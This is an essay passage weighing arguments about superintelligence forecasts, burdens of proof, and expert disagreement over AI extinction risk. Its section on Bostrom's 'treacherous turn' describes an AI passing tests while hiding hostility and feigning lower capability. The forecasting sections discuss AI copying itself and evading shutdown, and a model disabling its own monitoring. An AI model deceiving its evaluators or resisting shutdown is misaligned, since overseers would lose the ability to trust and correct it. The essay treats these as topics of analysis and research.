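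Neither obvious way of extrapolating the figures gives that date. If the devices had gained another 38 bits every four years, they would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020, whereas if they had become twenty times as fast every four years, they would have matched conversation, at about 160 words a minute, by around 2013.

Nordmann's charge of *unintelligibility* is harder to assess. He argues that people can't imagine themselves as something other than they are. They can imagine having a better memory or needing less sleep, but they have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity as a whole would be better. He asks, for example, whether a crowd of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King would start beating each other up. The objection has some force against Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with their machines, but little against the prediction that machines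 will outperform people, because nobody has to imagine being such a machine to understand the prediction.

His most practical objection is that ethical concern is scarce. In a short commentary, *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, complained that ethicists were discussing thought-reading devices while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using this treatment for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and its implanted electrodes can also change patients' moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip added that ethicists who debate a technology make its promises more credible, which is one reason its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for such debates.

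### What became of the "incredible" examples

Some of the futures Nordmann called incredible have since at least partly arrived. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Frank Willett implanted electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. A computer turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, about 40% of conversational speed. The workshop's date was too early, but its general expectation was reasonable.

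Nordmann could reply that this system detects attempts to move the mouth, not thoughts. In the same year, researchers at the University of Texas came closer to reading thoughts. Their program recovered the gist of stories that people silently imagined in a brain scanner, but only after each person had cooperated through many hours of training. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to cover data from the nervous system.

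Another of Nordmann's examples was human-level AI by 2050. It doesn't exist yet, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought there was about an even chance of it by then. He also mentioned proposals to hold machines criminally responsible as they acted more independently. AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, but the criminal law still holds people and companies responsible for what they do. Nobody has learned to stop ageing, and machines that assemble goods atom by atom haven't created global abundance.

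This record is a reason not to use "incredible" as a filter for which technologies to consider. Nordmann's judgement that a technology was too remote to discuss was a forecast, and it needed evidence as much as the enthusiasts' forecasts did. But the record doesn't show that the enthusiasts' ethical debates were useful. Their usefulness depends on whether they left anyone better prepared.

### Checking the knowledge first

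The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists refused to discuss speculative scenarios, she argued, they would leave scientists without guidance and have to abandon some of their own most important projects. In her view, they should work on whatever does the most good, even if other problems are more current or likely. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

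Roache is right that an unlikely problem can deserve more attention than a likely one. But comparing the two requires some idea of how unlikely the first is, and Nordmann complained that the enthusiasts hadn't given one.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, accepts speculation as part of thinking about new technology, provided that people first examine what knowledge lies behind it. Even then, he counts reflection on the speculative parts as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

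He also thinks Nordmann is wrong to ignore speculative futures, because they affect the present even if they never come true. Grunwald's *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* gives the example of the engineer Eric Drexler's "assembler", an imagined machine that would build objects atom by atom. Grunwald considers it scientifically unworkable, yet it helped to attract public money to nanotechnology. West Germany similarly spent about seven billion marks on a reactor at Kalkar that was supposed to help provide almost limitless energy but never produced any electricity. These are good reasons to study why people believe in a future, but not to prepare for it.

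Grunwald argues in *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment* that nobody can guarantee a forecast's reliability in advance, because any estimate of its reliability would be another forecast. He therefore judges forecasts by the reasons behind them. A fortune-teller may turn out to be right, but she gives no reasons that others can examine. Grunwald goes too far in setting reliability aside, since a forecaster's record on nearer questions provides some evidence of it. But forecasts about superintelligence have no such record of their own, so the reasons behind them matter a great deal.

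### Four steps for one claim

Grunwald lists six kinds of ingredient in people's pictures of the future, from proven knowledge to fantasy. We can turn his list into a procedure and apply it, for example, to the claim that once companies fully automate AI research, they will soon build a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, so governments must ban fully automated AI research.

1. *Separate the forecast from the demand.* The forecast is that automated research will soon produce a machine nobody can switch off. The demand is for a ban.

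2. *Sort the ingredients.* Each kind on Grunwald's list has an example in this claim:

| Kind of ingredient | Example |
|---|---|
| Established knowledge | AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies |
| Estimates that knowledge supports | AI caused most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace |
| Values | Keeping human control matters more than faster progress |
| Other things staying equal | Companies will still be able to get money, chips and electricity |
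| Unsupported suppositions | Each improvement will speed up the next enough to keep progress accelerating |
| Speculation | The machine will get round every safeguard |

3. *Remove the weakest ingredients and see what is left.* If progress doesn't keep accelerating, superintelligence may not come soon. If the safeguards work, people will be able to switch it off. Bostrom's argument gives a machine with a fixed goal a reason to resist, but doesn't show that it would succeed. The forecast therefore depends on the two least supported ingredients in the table.

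4. *Ask what to do about the parts that remain.* A rule that companies must disclose how much AI speeds up their research needs little more than the first two rows. Work on reliable off-switches makes sense if safeguards might fail, even if they probably won't. A ban requires much more of the forecast to be true, unless the possible harm is so large that a small chance of it is enough.

Sceptics' claims should go through the same steps. Someone who says that governments can ignore superintelligence because AI will always need human researchers also relies on an unsupported supposition.

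### How much can high stakes justify?

Nordmann and Rip quote the editors of a collection on nanoethics, who thought that even remote scenarios could be "so disruptive that they merit consideration". The editors expected irrelevant worries to do less harm than being unprepared. Many people argue for work on superintelligence in the same way, saying that even a small chance of it killing everyone justifies a great deal of effort.

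The difficulty is that anybody can invent a catastrophe. In 2007, Yudkowsky called an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless the victim gives him a few dollars. The victim thinks this is extremely unlikely, but the stranger can keep raising the number of threatened deaths until the threat seems to outweigh the doubt.

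One answer is that the opposite of an invented danger is equally well supported. Perhaps the stranger will kill those people only if he *does* get the money. With no evidence for either story, the victim has no more reason to pay than to refuse. A danger deserves attention when some evidence, other than the size of the disaster, makes it more likely than its opposite. Superintelligence meets this modest condition because AI has improved quickly and already helps to build its successors, though that is far from showing that it will be dangerous.

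Even a well-supported danger may not require action now. Suppose a dangerous machine would do a trillion dollars of damage, and a safety programme costing 10 billion dollars would prevent all of it if finished in time. The machine is at least ten years away, if it comes at all, and an unmistakable sign will appear four years before it arrives. A government can start the programme now or wait for the sign. The table gives the average net benefit of each choice in billions of dollars.

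| Chance of the machine | Time needed to prepare | Start now | Wait for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 90 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 years | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 3 years | −5 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 8 years | −5 | 0 |

In the first row, starting now costs 10 billion dollars and prevents an average of 100 billion dollars of damage. Waiting prevents just as much damage, but the government pays only if the sign appears, which happens in one case in ten. If preparation takes eight years, the sign comes too late to help, so the government should start now as long as the chance of the machine is above 1%.

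Nordmann and Rip answered the editors by pointing to opportunity costs, meaning the good the same resources could do elsewhere. If the 10 billion dollars could instead prevent 50 billion dollars of present harm, the chance of the machine would have to exceed 5% to justify starting now.

The best candidates for early work are therefore tasks that would take longer than the warning we are likely to get. Officials might draft an emergency law in a few months, but nobody knows how long it will take to make a very capable machine reliably do what people intend. The warning could also be short. *AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), reports Yudkowsky's suggestion that clear evidence might appear only within two years of human-level AI. If experts then spent a year arguing about whether the evidence was real, half of that time would be gone.

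The calculation fails if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss. Any chance of extinction, however small, would then be enough reason to act, and the mugger's threat would work again.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Bareis and colleagues think talk of extinction is drawing politicians' attention away from the harm AI already does. Their examples include the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

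For their review, they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They used terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and kept only papers in English that focused on existential risk and AI's role in it. The search found 233 items. After removing 45 duplicates, they checked the abstracts of the other 188 and selected 110 papers. They later dropped 29, leaving 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

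Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers gave probabilities and dates for events that nobody knows how to predict. One put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on, though Thorstad's was one of the few exceptions. This is a serious criticism, and Grunwald's sorting would expose the same weakness.

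It applies less well to the whole debate. The review left out most books, reports and blogs, where, by its own account, much of the argument takes place. The search also ended before METR and others published their measurements of AI research in 2026, which deal at length with computing power and other bottlenecks.

The claim about attention has weaker support. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention is limited, so the attention people give to one future must be taken from something else. They don't measure whether this has happened, and the 81 papers they chose couldn't show it, because all of them are about existential risk. They do give examples of political influence, such as a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction. But the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, and much of that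 law concerns present uses of AI, such as hiring and biometric surveillance. The speech evidently didn't stop the law, though it might have affected what else politicians did.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim more directly in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

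That is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. But the two concerns can still compete in a parliament or a charity, where a committee may have time for only one hearing or money for only one project. Some measures address both. A law that makes companies report serious failures could cover a hiring program that rejects qualified women as well as a model that disables its own monitoring.

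## Who must prove what, and what would count against each side?

A committee that can fund only one project may first ask which side has to prove its case. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because jailing an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators put it on the manufacturer, which must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. These rules decide what happens when the evidence is too weak to settle a question. They don't make either answer more likely to be true, so an acquittal doesn't prove that the accused is innocent.

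People who argue about superintelligence often confuse two burdens of proof. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will exist by 2030 has to support the prediction. A company that tries to build one arguably has to show that it will be safe, because everybody else shares the risk. A sceptic may be right that the prediction is unproven, but that doesn't make the company's plan safe. The company's critics also need more than the lack of a safety proof to show that its machine will kill people.

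The burden of proof can also shift during an argument. After METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, sceptics could no longer say that believers had no evidence of acceleration. They had to find a fault in the measurements or offer another explanation for them, such as extra computing power. But a believer doesn't shift the burden by saying "you can't prove it won't happen", since nobody can prove that about most imaginable events.

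### Possible, probable and impossible

How much a person has to prove depends on what she claims.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | One way it could happen | A proof that every way fails |
| It is probable | Evidence that makes it likelier than not | Stronger evidence the other way |
| It is impossible | A proof that every way fails | One working example |

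Decades of failed attempts to build a machine can make success in the near future less probable, but they don't prove that the machine is impossible, because the next attempt might use a new method.

Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three covered sides. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similar die to separate two questions. Only one side definitely has a star, so 1/6 is a reasonable answer to "how confident are you that a star will come up?" Four sides might have one, so 4/6 is a reasonable answer to "could a star come up?" In the mathematics that CSET recommends for AI risk, the lower figure measures *belief* and the higher one *plausibility*.

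If a die has one star, two blank sides and three covered sides, a sceptic who counts only the visible star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6. A believer who assumes the covered sides are also stars will put it at 4/6. The two may still agree about what is visible and what is covered. Uncovering a side brings their figures closer, since a blank lowers the believer's to 3/6 and a star raises the sceptic's to 2/6. Most of the uncertainty about AI likewise comes from ignorance rather than chance.

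### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini think that believers carry the heavier burden of proof. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide participants in the debate into *transformationalists*, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and *sceptics*, who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions but expect slower progress. Strong sceptics think such predictions are worthless or at least a poor use of time.

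According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, even if only by assumption:

1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
2. Over how long a period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation outrun the bottlenecks that slow it down, keep pace with them or fall behind?

According to one argument, transformationalists must defend the claims that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history follows a process that stays much the same over long periods, and that exponential progress will continue. Strong transformationalists must also be certain of all three.

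The strong version carries a heavy burden of proof. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 73% sure of all three together, which is far too low to call the outcome inevitable. But a person who expects human-level AI within five years doesn't need a law of history that holds for centuries. She doesn't need endless exponential growth either, because progress could level off after passing the human level.

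Weak sceptics carry a similar burden whenever they make predictions. Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition follows S-shaped curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional, but assuming an S-shaped curve evidently wasn't enough to predict where growth would level off.

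Strong sceptics have less to prove, as long as they don't go from saying "nobody can predict this" to saying "it won't happen". The economist Daron Acemoglu avoided that step when he limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

Fisher and Severini also give a practical reason to demand strong evidence from anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable. If governments and companies believe that somebody is bound to build it, each has a motive to get there first, and their race may make the prediction come true. But wrongly believing that it will never arrive is harmful too, because people would then fail to prepare.

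### When good behaviour proves nothing

Believers sometimes argue that seemingly reassuring evidence about AI shouldn't reassure us. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares Bostrom's version of this argument to sceptical theism.

Sceptical theists are responding to the problem of evil. Their opponents describe some horrible suffering that seems to serve no purpose and infer that it probably has none, so a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to make this inference, since the suffering may be necessary for some greater good that only God understands.

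Critics think this answer has unacceptable consequences. If God may have unknown reasons for allowing suffering, he may also have unknown reasons for lying in scripture. And someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree could no longer be confident that she ought to help, because the child's pain might serve a purpose she can't see.

Bostrom challenges a different inference, that a powerful AI is safe to release because it has behaved well in many tests inside a sealed environment, or "box". He argues that a hostile AI would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, a change he calls a *treacherous turn*. The AI might also pretend to be less capable than it was. Like the sceptical theists, Bostrom appeals to a mind that exceeds ours to block an inference from how things seem to how they are.

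Danaher thinks this also creates problems. Bostrom suggests that once an AI realises it needs to deceive people, it could hide that realisation, so they might have only a brief chance to notice it. Danaher concluded that any existing system might already have passed that point. For example, IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, might have been pretending to be less intelligent than it was. In his view, readers must either reject Bostrom's reasoning as absurd or worry even more than Bostrom does and consider shutting down every project of this kind.

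The AI safety writer Kaj Sotala objected that people know enough about how existing systems work to be confident that none has crossed this threshold. Danaher conceded that he had overstated the point. He still doubted that anyone would recognise when a future system had crossed it, because nobody has a good idea of what to look for.

Danaher's two options leave out the possibility of measuring how much evidence a test provides. Suppose that one machine in ten is hostile, and that friendly machines always pass a safety test while hostile ones fail one time in five. If the test results are independent, a machine that passes ten tests has about a 1% chance of being hostile. But if hostile machines can always recognise a test and pass it, the chance stays at 10% after any number of tests.

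Bostrom's argument therefore weakens one kind of evidence against one kind of machine. Developers can look for other evidence, such as what happens inside the machine or how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Sceptical theists cannot do the same, because nobody can inspect God or experiment on him. Experimenters have since caught AI systems hiding misbehaviour, so whether machines do this is now partly an empirical question.

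### Could anything refute *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this training to produce aims that nobody chose. They think a superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to keep people alive.

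The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, attacked the book that November in an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complained that the book's case rests on theory and parables instead of evidence, and that the good behaviour of present AI systems doesn't seem to count against it.

One reply is that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a prediction that could fail. If somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods and people survive, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. They also argue that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as Yudkowsky argued about Kasparov's chess. Tests on today's systems do little to reassure them because, they argue, an AI too weak to overpower humanity is in a different situation from one that could, and people would get only one attempt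 with the stronger machine.

The prediction of extinction can't be tested yet, but it isn't unfalsifiable. An unfalsifiable claim is one that no observation could ever count against, such as Russell's hypothesis that the universe began five minutes ago. The prediction of extinction is more like the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's 1930 proposal that neutrinos exist. Pauli feared that nobody would ever detect one, but experimenters did in 1956.

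The delay still matters because a test that comes after the disaster can't help anyone prevent it. But people can examine parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in advance, such as whether training keeps giving AI systems aims that their developers didn't intend, and whether methods that correct a weaker model still work on a stronger one. If, through several generations of much more capable models, developers could read a model's aims from its inner workings and correctly predict what it would do in unfamiliar situations, that would count heavily against their argument, even though nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

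Believers also have to let test results count against their view. If they would worry more when a model misbehaves, they have to worry at least slightly less when it doesn't. They can't count bad behaviour as confirmation and then explain away good behaviour as the model hiding its intentions. Sceptics break the same rule if they take every well-behaved model as evidence of safety but dismiss every misbehaving one as the product of an artificial experiment.

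### Sceptics who say "never"

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the strongest kind of sceptical claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). In outline, they argue:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough for that.
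4. So human-level general AI is impossible, and so is a singularity.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport answers Landgrebe and Smith by distinguishing two meanings of "cannot" in the third step of their argument. An *epistemic* cannot means that nobody currently knows a method, and a *logical* cannot means that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical one, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the epistemic one.

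For example, it is logically impossible for a program to always tell whether any other program will eventually stop, and no later invention can change that. The proof uses the same trick as Putnam's argument about predicting digits, which is to construct a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first one predicts for it.

Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof about the halting problem as an example of the impossibility they have in mind, but they don't provide a similar proof of their own. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of models, but they rule out a large enough discovery, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. As Rapaport points out, hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

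He also rejects the second step. AI researchers usually want a machine that gets results similar to a person's, whether or not it works in the same way. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith also set the standard too high by requiring nearly perfect models. People constantly act on incomplete models of the world, and they crash cars and miss puns as a result. A standard of intelligence that ruled out such mistakes would exclude people too.

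Some of the book's claims can already be checked against events. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long, sensible conversations, which is at least some evidence against that claim, although they still make mistakes. Rapaport was also too pessimistic when he wrote that language models lacked any real ability to reason, since AI systems proved major theorems three years later.

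His reply leaves open the possibility of human-level AI but doesn't make it likely, since engineers learn nothing about how to build the machine from a failed proof that it's impossible.

### Can a sceptic fear what is impossible?

The science journalist Adam Becker dismisses superintelligence in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), the astronomer Milan Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while also wanting heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. Ćirković compares this to insuring against vampires, which would be worthwhile only if they existed.

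Believing that superintelligence is impossible conflicts with wanting rules on its development only if the reason for the rules is that it might arrive. Governments ban the sale of fake cancer cures because the cures don't work. A sceptic could likewise want to restrain companies because they waste electricity or gain too much power while chasing an impossible machine. Hopeless projects also drain resources, so it is consistent to say that people will never settle space and that trying to will drain resources, though Ćirković sees a similar contradiction there. His objection would succeed against someone who said both that superintelligence is impossible and that it might kill everyone.

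Becker would still have to support the word "impossible". Ćirković says that people will one day know whether superintelligent AI is possible, unless they go extinct first. That holds only if the answer is yes. Building one would prove Becker wrong, but if nobody has built one by the year 3000, people still won't know whether a better method would have worked. In a 2018 essay that Ćirković quotes, Becker used Pauli's neutrino to argue that demanding falsifiability "without any sort of subtlety" would hold science back. Believers in superintelligence can reasonably ask for the same patience with their own hard-to-test claims.

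Ćirković also has a burden of proof, because he calls the fear that AI will exterminate humanity "unsupported nonsense". He argues that older forms of life usually survive when new ones appear, as bacteria did after complex cells arose and lizards did after mammals spread. But these examples show only that older forms can survive, and many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

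### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

That pattern of extinction came up repeatedly in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together for an *adversarial collaboration*. In this method, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which had 22 participants.

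The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In an earlier tournament, each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

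Participants debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, held a video call with an opponent in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change someone's views about the year 2100. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into forecasting questions.

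Hardly anyone adopted the other side's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments much as the other side did.

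For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was and how it would change their forecast. This makes it harder to hold a belief that no evidence could count against. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. She must then lower her estimate to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen, so that her expected forecast stays at 20%.

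The next table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, both if an event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so they may not fit together as neatly as Alice's.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
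| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance, compared with 25% in the concerned group. Whether this would be found was the best question for bringing the groups together, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. A war between major powers would have widened the gap by doubling the concerned group's estimate while leaving the sceptics' close to zero.

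People can also interpret the same result differently. If an AI resists being switched off, a worried person may imagine it holding out against a government, while a sceptic may imagine a program that only technically meets the definition of resistance. A crux works only if it is worded precisely enough to settle such arguments beforehand.

The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of some severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant chose 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

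A disagreement about the burden of proof lay behind these dates. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted real demonstrations of danger before accepting a long theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived, so they wanted reasons to think that humans would be an exception. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' best argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go right for humans to survive.

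The organisers had chosen these people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how far apart experts in general are. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. People rarely change their minds completely in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but people forecasting a catastrophe by 2100 mostly have to wait for the outcome.

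### What has happened since

The earlier tournament had 169 participants in 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so neither group can use its record to shift the burden of proof to the other. Both groups predicted at least one AI milestone too late. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

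AI has since proved major theorems. The last row of the table suggests that this should barely change either side's view of the danger. Anyone who now says those proofs show that catastrophe is near, or far off, is using a test that neither group thought informative in 2023.

Opinion has moved in newer surveys of larger panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June both groups thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so someone could accept this forecast and still agree with the 2023 sceptics about existential catastrophe.

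More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that these answers will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from everyone else. If the best forecasters are mostly on one side, that side will deserve some extra trust, though less for its forecasts about 2100 than for those about 2035.
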